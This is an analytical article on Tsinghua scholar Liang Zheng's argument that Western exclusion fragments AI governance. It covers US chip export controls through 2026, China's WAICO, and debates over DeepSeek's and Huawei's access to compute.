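# Liang Zheng on US-China technology competition, export controls and AI decoupling

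## Liang Zheng and the US restrictions on AI technology

Liang Zheng (梁正) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). He works on how governments regulate artificial intelligence and comments on the subject in Chinese media. He argues that the United States and some other Western countries keep the rest of the world out of AI development in the name of security, and that this splits the rules for a technology whose risks everyone shares.

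The most concrete American restrictions are export controls, government rules that prohibit selling certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers or require a licence to do so. Since October 2022 the US government has used them to keep China from getting the most powerful AI chips. It has revised the rules repeatedly, and in 2025 and 2026 it loosened some while tightening others, so any judgement about "the chip ban" depends a good deal on the date.

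### Liang and his institute

Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management listed four posts for Liang when it republished his March 2024 interview with CGTN (2024), the international channel of China's state broadcaster. He is a professor in the school, vice dean of I-AIIG, director of the university's AI governance research centre and deputy director of its centre for research on science and technology policy. Some news reports call him the director of I-AIIG, but the institute's dean is Xue Lan. Liang is a different person from Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, and from the political scientist Zheng Yongnian.

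I-AIIG publishes annual reports and academic papers and runs a yearly forum on AI cooperation and governance. Judging by its website, much of its recent activity has involved the United Nations. In July 2026 it co-hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and in September it took part in a session in New York during the General Assembly. In August 2026 Liang represented the institute in a series of lectures on AI ethics for more than 300 competition entrants.

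*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, often as advisers to senior Party leaders. The Party also influences universities, whose presidents are generally Party officials and whose research priorities stay in line with national objectives. I-AIIG has made recommendations on China's domestic AI rules. In February 2025 it co-hosted the Paris launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Xue is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and he chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021.

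Those ties belong to the institute and to Xue. They put Liang near policymaking, but they are not evidence that he advises the government himself or that any official approved what he said.

Liang's statements have reached foreign readers largely through state media. CGTN chose which of his remarks to quote and which to paraphrase. Its interview is decent evidence of what he will argue in public but poor evidence of what he leaves out, since a state broadcaster is unlikely to carry criticism of China's own restrictions. Still, he did more than repeat diplomatic talking points. He described large AI models as a "black box", warned that AI "may act against human beings", and defended regulation against complaints from industry.

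Some of Liang's language resembles Beijing's. He told CGTN that Western countries exclude others "in the name of so-called security and value". In November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But Guo was talking about a specific chip rule, and Liang mentions neither chips nor export licences in the CGTN interview, so the ministry's words should not be taken as his view on them.

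### Chips, compute and licences

Advanced AI chips, such as those Nvidia and Huawei make, are processors for training and running large AI models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, using a huge body of data. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition that can run in parallel, so each chip has many small arithmetic units next to very fast memory, and developers link thousands of chips together.

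A company with more compute, or processing power, can train larger AI models, run more experiments and serve more users. American officials have based policy on that relationship. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) explains that the global chip rule of January 2025 rested on the premise that greater scale in computing power, data and users would probably unlock major breakthroughs within a decade. Customs officers can also stop chips more easily than ideas, because chips are physical objects.

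Regulators set limits on chips using "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. Some rules also limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory, because a chip running a trained model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

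The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export licensing system. An exporter works out whether it needs a licence from the product's category, destination, buyer and use. If it does, it applies, and BIS and other agencies decide. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, which makes the requirement close to a ban.

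The rules also apply outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, including chips from Taiwan. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it operates, a requirement dating from November 2023.

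### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The first broad controls came in October 2022, under President Biden, and covered both advanced AI chips and the machines for making advanced semiconductors. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, explained the approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence": few technologies, tightly guarded. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, doubts that the yard was ever small. He points out that the rule treated 16- and 14-nanometre chip production as advanced when leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5. (Triolo is a critic of the controls and a senior vice president for China at a business consultancy.)

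Nvidia responded with the A800, a chip made for China that stayed within the limits. The 2022 test combined processing power with the speed of a chip's links to other chips, and the A800 had slower links. In October 2023 BIS changed the test to cover such chips. The new rules also extended licensing requirements to countries in Central Asia and the Middle East, partly because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its Entity List of restricted companies.

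Another package on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment followed in December 2024. Triolo counts more than a thousand Chinese firms added to the Entity List since 2022. He also infers three aims from the bureau's documents: to deny adversaries military, surveillance and cyber capabilities, to preserve American advantages in computing and AI, and to steer the world towards supply chains that the US government trusts.

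In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have governed chip exports worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised its official aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions. The rule sorted countries into tiers. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed shut out. Each remaining country had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, which an agreement with Washington could double. A company in one of these countries could buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful models.

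The diffusion rule comes closer than any other American measure to what Liang had described ten months earlier. When CGTN published his interview in March 2024, most countries could still buy advanced chips without a licence. Even the diffusion rule rationed chips to the middle group rather than excluding it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who favoured keeping some form of tiers, still warned about the perception that the rule would permanently shut out the Global South.

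The rule never came into operation. In May 2025, under President Trump and amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the bureau formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Many accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the repeal.

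Policy towards China itself shifted back and forth over the same period. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia and its competitors that they needed licences even for chips they had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, including Nvidia's H20, which is well suited to running models. Three months later it let H20 shipments resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In November 2025 BIS also suspended a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended.

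In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The regulation followed on 15 January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 clears both limits, and Nvidia's newer and faster chips do not. The conditions are long:

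- Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' performance before they leave.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places.

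BIS justified the change as necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". The earlier bans rested on the same argument, but the change allows China to have good chips, provided American buyers have more and better ones.

Few H200s reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Beijing was also restricting imports. In August it let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's US allowance was reportedly up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Kessler had meanwhile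 pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China altogether, despite having US approval. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", in a Bloomberg story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

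A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent time on one in a data centre abroad, and the newest rule restricts this. BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the seller knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP across linked facilities, or about 760 H200s. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have US headquarters.

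BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop remote computing from undermining the existing limits on physical shipments, and that the United States still wanted the world to adopt its technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". The press release calls that technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that when Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in September, they agreed to set up the channel and, according to the White House, to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

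US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, on suspicion that it diverted Nvidia chips to China. US officials evidently weigh relations with Beijing as well as security. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Many in Congress want to limit such discretion. Senate bills would let legislators review chip licences for China and would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

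Trump and Xi met again, this time in Shenzhen, on the day the new rule took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that they exchanged warm words but reached no settlement on AI chips or export controls.

### Export controls and decoupling

Decoupling is the separation of two countries' technology industries, so that each relies less on the other's suppliers, researchers and markets. Export controls are one cause of decoupling, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Limits on investment, joint research, the movement of skilled people and access to AI models can all have the same effect, even when no chips are involved.

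Some of these are already at work between the United States and China. American rules on what US citizens and residents may do for Chinese chipmakers forced companies to withdraw staff from Chinese plants, and Triolo complains that the companies lost sight of what was happening there. In October 2026 Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies, which restricts purchases rather than exports. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry denounced the order as discriminatory. China also has leverage. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and it has long pursued self-sufficiency in AI hardware and software.

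US export controls do not by themselves determine how much American hardware Chinese companies use. After the US loosened its controls on the H200, trade in the chip stayed small because China rationed imports, and it ended when Nvidia withdrew. Meanwhile, Chinese companies continued to depend on American hardware by renting it in Southeast Asian data centres, even though the ban on selling the best chips to China remained in place. Liang's criticism that Western governments exclude others applies most directly to the export rules, but it does not account for China's import licensing.

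## Liang's argument that exclusion divides AI governance

Export rules are only part of what Liang objects to. In most of his published remarks, Western countries shut others out of the talks about AI's rules, and access to the technology itself comes second. His statements are short, and a reader has to piece the argument together from an interview, a few newspaper columns and some scattered quotations. It runs roughly like this:

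1. AI creates risks that cross borders, so no country can manage them alone.
2. Managing them takes common rules, and common rules take broad agreement.
3. The United States and some other Western countries keep others out, citing security and values.
4. Exclusion stops many countries from contributing and erodes the trust that agreement depends on.
5. The rules therefore split between competing groups, and the shared risks go unmanaged.

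### From exclusion to fragmentation

The third step of Liang's argument changed between his two main statements. In March 2024 he told CGTN that Western countries were excluding others from "the development of AI". He said this created a high risk of fragmentation, the division of AI governance into rival groups of countries with separate rules and standards. Eleven months later, in *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, an article for the state newspaper China Daily, Liang (2025) complained instead that "exclusive circles" had closed off discussions of AI governance. A country can face either kind of exclusion without the other. It might attend every summit, for example, and still be unable to buy the best chips. Liang doesn't mention the change, which makes it easy to take evidence for one complaint as evidence for both.

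Liang also described the motive differently. In 2024 he mentioned security, but only to dismiss it as "so-called". In 2025 he attributed the circles to "ideological considerations" and did not mention security, so he did not have to address the security argument.

Liang (2025) came closest to discussing the chip rules in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, an August 2025 column for Xinhua. He contrasted China's new Global AI Governance Action Plan with the AI plan that the White House had published three days earlier. He listed several American aims, including stricter enforcement of export controls on compute and encouragement for allies to adopt similar controls, but commented only that the "geopolitical undertones are unmistakable". He didn't say how the controls had affected Chinese developers or anyone else. Part of his evidence for China's better intentions was that its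 plan uses "global" 20 times and "international" 16 times, which shows little more than how Beijing wanted the plan to sound.

Liang's argument depends most on its fourth step, about trust, which he asserts without evidence. An incident from March 2026 offers some support. The organisers of a leading AI conference cited a US sanctions list in barring certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers. The China Association for Science and Technology and several other Chinese groups responded by boycotting the conference, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026). Shutting out some scholars led others to stay away by choice, which is the mechanism Liang describes. But academics have less to lose from a boycott than governments have from walking out of talks on AI risk, so the incident is only limited evidence of how governments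 would respond to exclusion.

His 2025 article also complicates the last step of this argument. Liang lists three obstacles to a global system, the first being the exclusive circles. Another is the weak position of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, which are short of infrastructure, technical resources and trained people. He also lists competition between countries to influence AI standards, which leaves governance fragmented. He had attributed fragmentation to exclusion in the 2024 interview, but here he attributes it to this competition, and he doesn't claim that only Western countries are competing.

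That seems right. A standard might specify how to test a model or label its output, and a company whose products already comply saves money when other countries adopt it. So governments would compete over standards even if every meeting were open to all. An open meeting also doesn't help a country much if it has nobody to send. In a report presented at a 2026 forum, I-AIIG used data from 92 countries and found large gaps in AI capability and uneven participation in international standards. Opening the exclusive circles would leave most of those gaps in place.

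Liang also uses a premise from the Chinese government, which he attributes to China, that failing to develop "constitutes the greatest insecurity". If so, a government that withholds technology in the name of security makes other countries less secure. Liang doesn't state that conclusion explicitly, and it wouldn't refute the American position. US officials worry about what a rival's armed forces might do with AI, while poor countries have reason to worry about being left behind. Both dangers can be real, and the premise gives no way to weigh them against each other.

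In his August 2025 column Liang goes further, writing in his own voice that the "ultimate goal of AI governance is development". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark to CGTN that people might have to restrain an AI they cannot reason with, as they keep a monkey in a zoo. Perhaps he thinks safety rules serve development in the long run, since he told the same interviewer that an industry without red lines runs greater risks.

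### Who is left out

Liang doesn't name any of the exclusive circles, but *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* names some: the G7 group of rich democracies, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. GovAI, a British research centre, published the paper shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The paper criticises the fact that important early discussions took place in forums without the Global South. GovAI has no stake in Chinese diplomacy, so its paper supports Liang's claim better than anything a Chinese ministry has published.

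The closest match to his description came in June 2026, more than two years after the CGTN interview. Quartz (2026) reported that G7 governments debated a framework that would limit access to American AI systems to countries they considered trustworthy allies. The Trump administration had also imposed export controls on the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer. The Next Web (2026) added that the G7 had not invited China and that nobody had consulted the Global South about the framework. Both of Liang's complaints apply here, because a small group discussed who should have the technology without including the countries it might refuse.

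China has not been kept out of AI governance as a whole, however. It attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks alongside the United States. In July 2024 it led a UN General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. China Daily reports that 143 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored the resolution and that the Assembly adopted it unanimously.

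Liang's closest reply is his remark to CGTN that the British summit "must involve China", which he made after the summit had taken place with China present. His 2025 article counts that summit, its successor in Seoul, and the AI safety institutes set up by the United States, Canada, Britain, Singapore and Japan as signs of growing consensus. Including the institutes is odd, because a set of institutes run by America and its partners looks like the kind of exclusive group he criticises. A narrower claim still holds, which is that some influential groups exclude China, more of them exclude poorer countries, and the exclusion was more pronounced in 2026 than when he first complained of it.

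Even so, there is a case for small groups. Governments with similar outlooks can agree faster, as GovAI points out while arguing for wider participation. Liang's own description of the global consensus strengthens this case. In the Xinhua column, he calls the consensus "fragile, weakly binding" and stuck at the lowest common denominator. Bringing in more countries could make it weaker still, because agreements that nearly everyone will sign tend to require little of anyone. Liang would presumably answer that a strict agreement among a few allies doesn't bind the country whose AI worries them most. That answer is good where the risk comes from China, but weaker on questions such as how to label synthetic video.

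### What Liang proposes

Liang wants governments to negotiate AI rules through the United Nations, developers to share more of their technology, and richer countries to help poorer ones learn to use it. Most of this is Chinese government policy, and the official wording often came first. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development, and called for making AI available to the public on open-source terms. Liang gave his interview to CGTN about five months later.

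The dates don't prove that the borrowing goes only one way. Liang called global governance fragmented in February 2025. Premier Li Qiang used the same word that July, when he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing*. Li also complained about the short supply of AI chips, a subject on which he was more direct than Liang. The word "fragmented" was in common use by then, and there is no sign that Li took it from Liang.

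Two of Liang's comments on Chinese initiatives add very little and give a sceptical government no reason to change its mind. He told the Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, that China's July 2025 action plan offered "a fair sharing of development opportunities" to developing countries and smaller companies (Zhang and Chen, 2025, *China issues action plan for global AI governance*). In October 2025 he said on a television programme that the Global Governance Initiative, a separate and broader Chinese proposal, could help build a system "not about winners or losers" (CGTN, *Expert*).

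In an interview for China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025), Liang pointed out that developers train many AI systems on English-language data, which leaves other languages and cultures poorly represented. A treaty would not end this kind of exclusion, which no government ordered. He also called human expertise the decisive factor in AI progress and said that talent was unevenly spread around the world. If he is right, poorer countries may benefit more from training people than from a place at the G7.

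Open release is an obvious answer to exclusion, and Chinese policy treats it as one. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model, and no export official has to approve each copy. But in discussions with foreign experts at an online conference in April 2026, Liang said that open-source development also needs stronger governance capacity, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026). The institute's short report doesn't give his reasons. One likely reason is that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so the authorities wherever somebody runs it have to prevent misuse. The poorer countries that openness is supposed to help are also the ones whose institutions Liang considers least prepared. Sharing models without helping to build those institutions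 could leave those countries worse protected.

At the same event he called for more dialogue between China and Europe on standards and named autonomous driving and healthcare as fields where the two complement each other. This proposal is more modest than a global framework and probably easier to carry out. It also suggests that he doesn't regard "the West" as a single bloc.

Four days earlier, 16 Chinese scientific societies had issued their own initiative on AI governance, which condemned "technological hegemony" and "exclusive 'small circles'". Xinhua quotes the initiative and Liang in the same article, so readers could easily attribute these phrases to him. His own remarks were milder. He said scientific groups should help build consensus and define boundaries. According to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*, he also said that governance is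 falling behind the technology and that capability gaps between countries are widening, but he blamed nobody for either.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has since built its own institution. Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation body in July 2025, and 29 governments signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. SESEC noted in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

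WAICO complicates Liang's argument. In February 2025, he called for an inclusive mechanism "within the UN framework". WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. No Western country signed, and The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* describes it as a bid for a parallel structure beyond Western influence. If fragmentation means rival groups of countries with separate rules, a Chinese-led group without the West could add to it.

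The Chinese government defends WAICO as open to anyone. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said before the signing that China welcomed all parties, according to Zhao (2026), in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*. This openness distinguishes WAICO from organisations that reject applicants, but WAICO could still fragment AI governance, because governments can divide into camps by choosing to join different organisations. Liang says little about this possibility. He treats division as the result of some countries excluding others.

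WAICO's effect on AI governance depends largely on what it does. If it mostly trains officials and helps members build data centres, it needn't conflict with the UN or the G7. If it writes technical standards that its members adopt in place of others, companies may have to build different products for different blocs. The early evidence is mixed. China founded WAICO days after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the Shanghai conference held alongside the launch produced a UN framework for industrial AI developed with Chinese and British institutions, according to China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026).

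A more basic disagreement is whether a single system is desirable. Brookings, an American think tank, considers attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and regards today's decentralised efforts as a better fit for a technology that changes so quickly. Liang might accept part of this, since he too asks for governance that adapts. Although both arrangements can be called "fragmented", Brookings is defending many overlapping bodies whose members can learn from one another, while Liang mostly fears two blocs that barely talk.

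### China's own restrictions and ambitions

Critics say Beijing does what it accuses Washington of doing. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published by an Australian defence think tank, describes President Xi Jinping's complaint about "overstretching the national security concept" as particularly brazen because China itself treats trade, data, finance and access to rare earths as security matters. China's licences for rare earths and its limits on imported AI chips are consistent with this criticism.

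China's own restrictions weaken the version of the argument that treats exclusion as a Western habit, though they do not show that American restrictions are justified. Liang's texts do not respond directly to this objection. His claim that China balances development with security could excuse Chinese restrictions, but an American official could defend export controls in the same way. And if failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, that should count against Chinese limits on rare earths wherever they hold back another country's industry.

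The other charge is that China uses governance diplomacy to seek power and sales. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that setting standards helps a country's companies keep an edge in world markets. They expect the spread of Chinese rules to make Chinese models easier to export and to raise costs for American companies. They also say that Chinese regulators have so far viewed model safety mainly in terms of regime security. One Chinese safety benchmark, for instance, has a category for "sensitive politics" that covers territorial sovereignty and historical issues.

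The Strategist quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, as saying that China wants access to foreign models, talent and chips because it needs them at this stage. That is surely true, but Liang's argument could still be sound, since countries often have selfish reasons for asking for fair treatment. The critics do, however, undermine Liang's claim that China views AI governance as an area for cooperation rather than competition. In the same China Daily article, he regrets that countries compete to shape AI rules and recommends a Chinese philosophy that "can guide the world", which a foreign reader may well see as part of that competition.

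Liang's replies are mostly assurances. In the Xinhua column he insists that China's talk of AI as a public good is "more than rhetoric" and that concrete measures support it. Xi did promise developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. But that is about a thousand places a year for the whole developing world, and the centres have so far only been promised.

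The critics disagree about the remedy. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to join multilateral talks and shape them, which would put Washington in the forums where Liang says he wants it. The Strategist calls for democracies to strengthen AI governance together before China can write the rules, and warns that Chinese norms would ignore human and political rights. Liang would call that group of democracies an exclusive circle. Its members would answer that a forum open to every government may have to leave those rights out, and Liang's phrase "so-called security and value" doesn't address that objection.

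## Whether chip restrictions hold back Chinese AI

Liang does not appear to have said in public whether the chip restrictions are slowing Chinese AI, or anything specific about compute or self-reliance in chips. His dean, Xue Lan, has spoken on these subjects, crediting DeepSeek's success to open-source efficiency over sheer computing power in CGTN's *DeepSeek shows how innovation can outpace raw computing power, says expert* (2025). Xue was also on the expert panel that Bit Wise (2024) translated for the newsletter ChinaTalk in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, but Liang was not.

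In March 2024, those panellists saw talent as a bigger obstacle than compute. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, admitted there was a bottleneck in computing power but called it "a relatively short-term problem". More than two years later, Chinese developers still complain about the bottleneck.

### Substitution or shortage

Opponents of the controls think they backfire because Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips learn to do more with weaker ones and buy from Chinese chipmakers instead, while American companies lose the sales. The market figures fit this account. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95% to under 60%. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu has since said the company's Ascend chips outsell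 Nvidia's in China, although Huawei concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

Beijing has also limited China's access to US chips. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had not sold any H200 chips to China because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them.

Supporters of the controls think Chinese companies are short of compute and cannot overcome this soon. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia and that this is evidence the controls are working.

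The Trump administration's policy on the H200 falls between these positions. Officials argued that good but not cutting-edge American chips would keep China dependent on US technology and weaken its drive for independence, Michigan Public (2025) reported. After Washington offered the H200, however, Beijing held up nearly all of the chips for months, which counts against that theory. It also counts against McGuire's view that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, since a government that wanted only a better offer would probably have accepted this one.

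### DeepSeek

Both sides cite DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable reasoning model startled American investors in January 2025. Much of the excitement arose because V3, the base for that reasoning model, reportedly cost about $5.6 million to train.

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that was legal to sell in China until October 2023. In its research paper, the company reported using 2,788,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), roughly equal to 2,000 chips running for 58 days. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the cost was $5.576 million.

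The sum covers only the final, successful run. As Allen told the House science committee, it leaves out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek needed to learn how to do that run. Since the calculation is chip time multiplied by a price, it also leaves out salaries, data and the cost of serving users afterwards. DeepSeek also had substantial resources. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had earlier put roughly $180 million into two data centres. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other companies in China, all major technology firms, held so many chips at the time.

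V3 is good evidence that clever engineering can save a lot of compute. But because DeepSeek had large numbers of American chips, V3 does little to show that a company can do without them.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to agree. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors in 2026, according to meeting minutes seen by the business news service Yicai. He attributed even the differences in talent and applications to compute, nearly the opposite of what the 2024 panel had concluded. Zhang reported on the minutes in July in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, but neither Liang Wenfeng nor DeepSeek had confirmed that they were genuine.

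According to the minutes, DeepSeek trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and has computing resources equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which arrived in the two months before the report. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the American developer xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. DeepSeek, probably China's most admired AI laboratory, had about 3% of that amount half a year later.

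The minutes also include a point for the other side, that DeepSeek got comparable results with about a twentieth of its rivals' computing power. This is hard to reconcile with being a year or more behind, unless "comparable" means matching what American models could do earlier. Following usually takes less computing power than leading, because the follower knows which methods worked and can skip many of the failures. Some of DeepSeek's saving therefore probably comes from being behind, and the company would lose that part if it caught up.

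DeepSeek's founder complained about chips well before this funding round gave him a motive to tell investors that resources would close the gap. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes him as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". By 2026 money was a problem as well. He told investors that the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters at a time, against tens of billions for the best Chinese ones, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on compute. If he is right, lifting every export control would still leave DeepSeek well short of the money to train one.

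### Huawei and Nvidia

Huawei is the main candidate to fill the shortage. McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, measured by TPP, the metric regulators use. He expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. In 2026 testimony, Feith gave a range of five to eight times and noted that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still lagged behind Nvidia's 2022 H100.

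TPP measures peak speed, which chips rarely reach. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, although their specifications are much closer. Statements by company bosses are less useful. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wanted permission to sell in China, said that China was "right behind us", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2025 that the US was exaggerating Huawei's achievements and that its chips were still a generation behind, according to China Daily.

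Huawei says it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. McGuire tested this by multiplying estimated chip output by performance per chip. His high estimate for Huawei is double the most optimistic public figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, chips made | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei, middle estimate | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, high estimate | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
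| Huawei's total compute as a share of Nvidia's, high estimate | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the high estimate, Huawei's output grows fivefold in two years and Nvidia's only a little more than twofold, yet Huawei's share of compute still falls. The whole decline comes from the assumption that Nvidia's chips will pull further ahead of Huawei's in performance, so the forecast is sensitive to changes in either company's roadmap. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters. McGuire had expected the 960, the first Huawei chip to beat the H200, only at the end of 2027, and he left it out of that year's output. His 2% may therefore be too low, but Huawei's share would still be small unless he is wrong by a very wide margin. Peddie also reports that Huawei admits supply can't keep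 up with demand.

One of McGuire's comparisons overstates Nvidia's lead. He expects Huawei to make about 600 of its SuperPod systems by 2027 while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks. But a SuperPod contains 8,192 chips and an Nvidia rack 72, so the ratio is about one to four in chips, compared with one to 500 in systems. According to the DeepSeek minutes, the SuperPod matches Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and Huawei's main constraint is how many it can produce.

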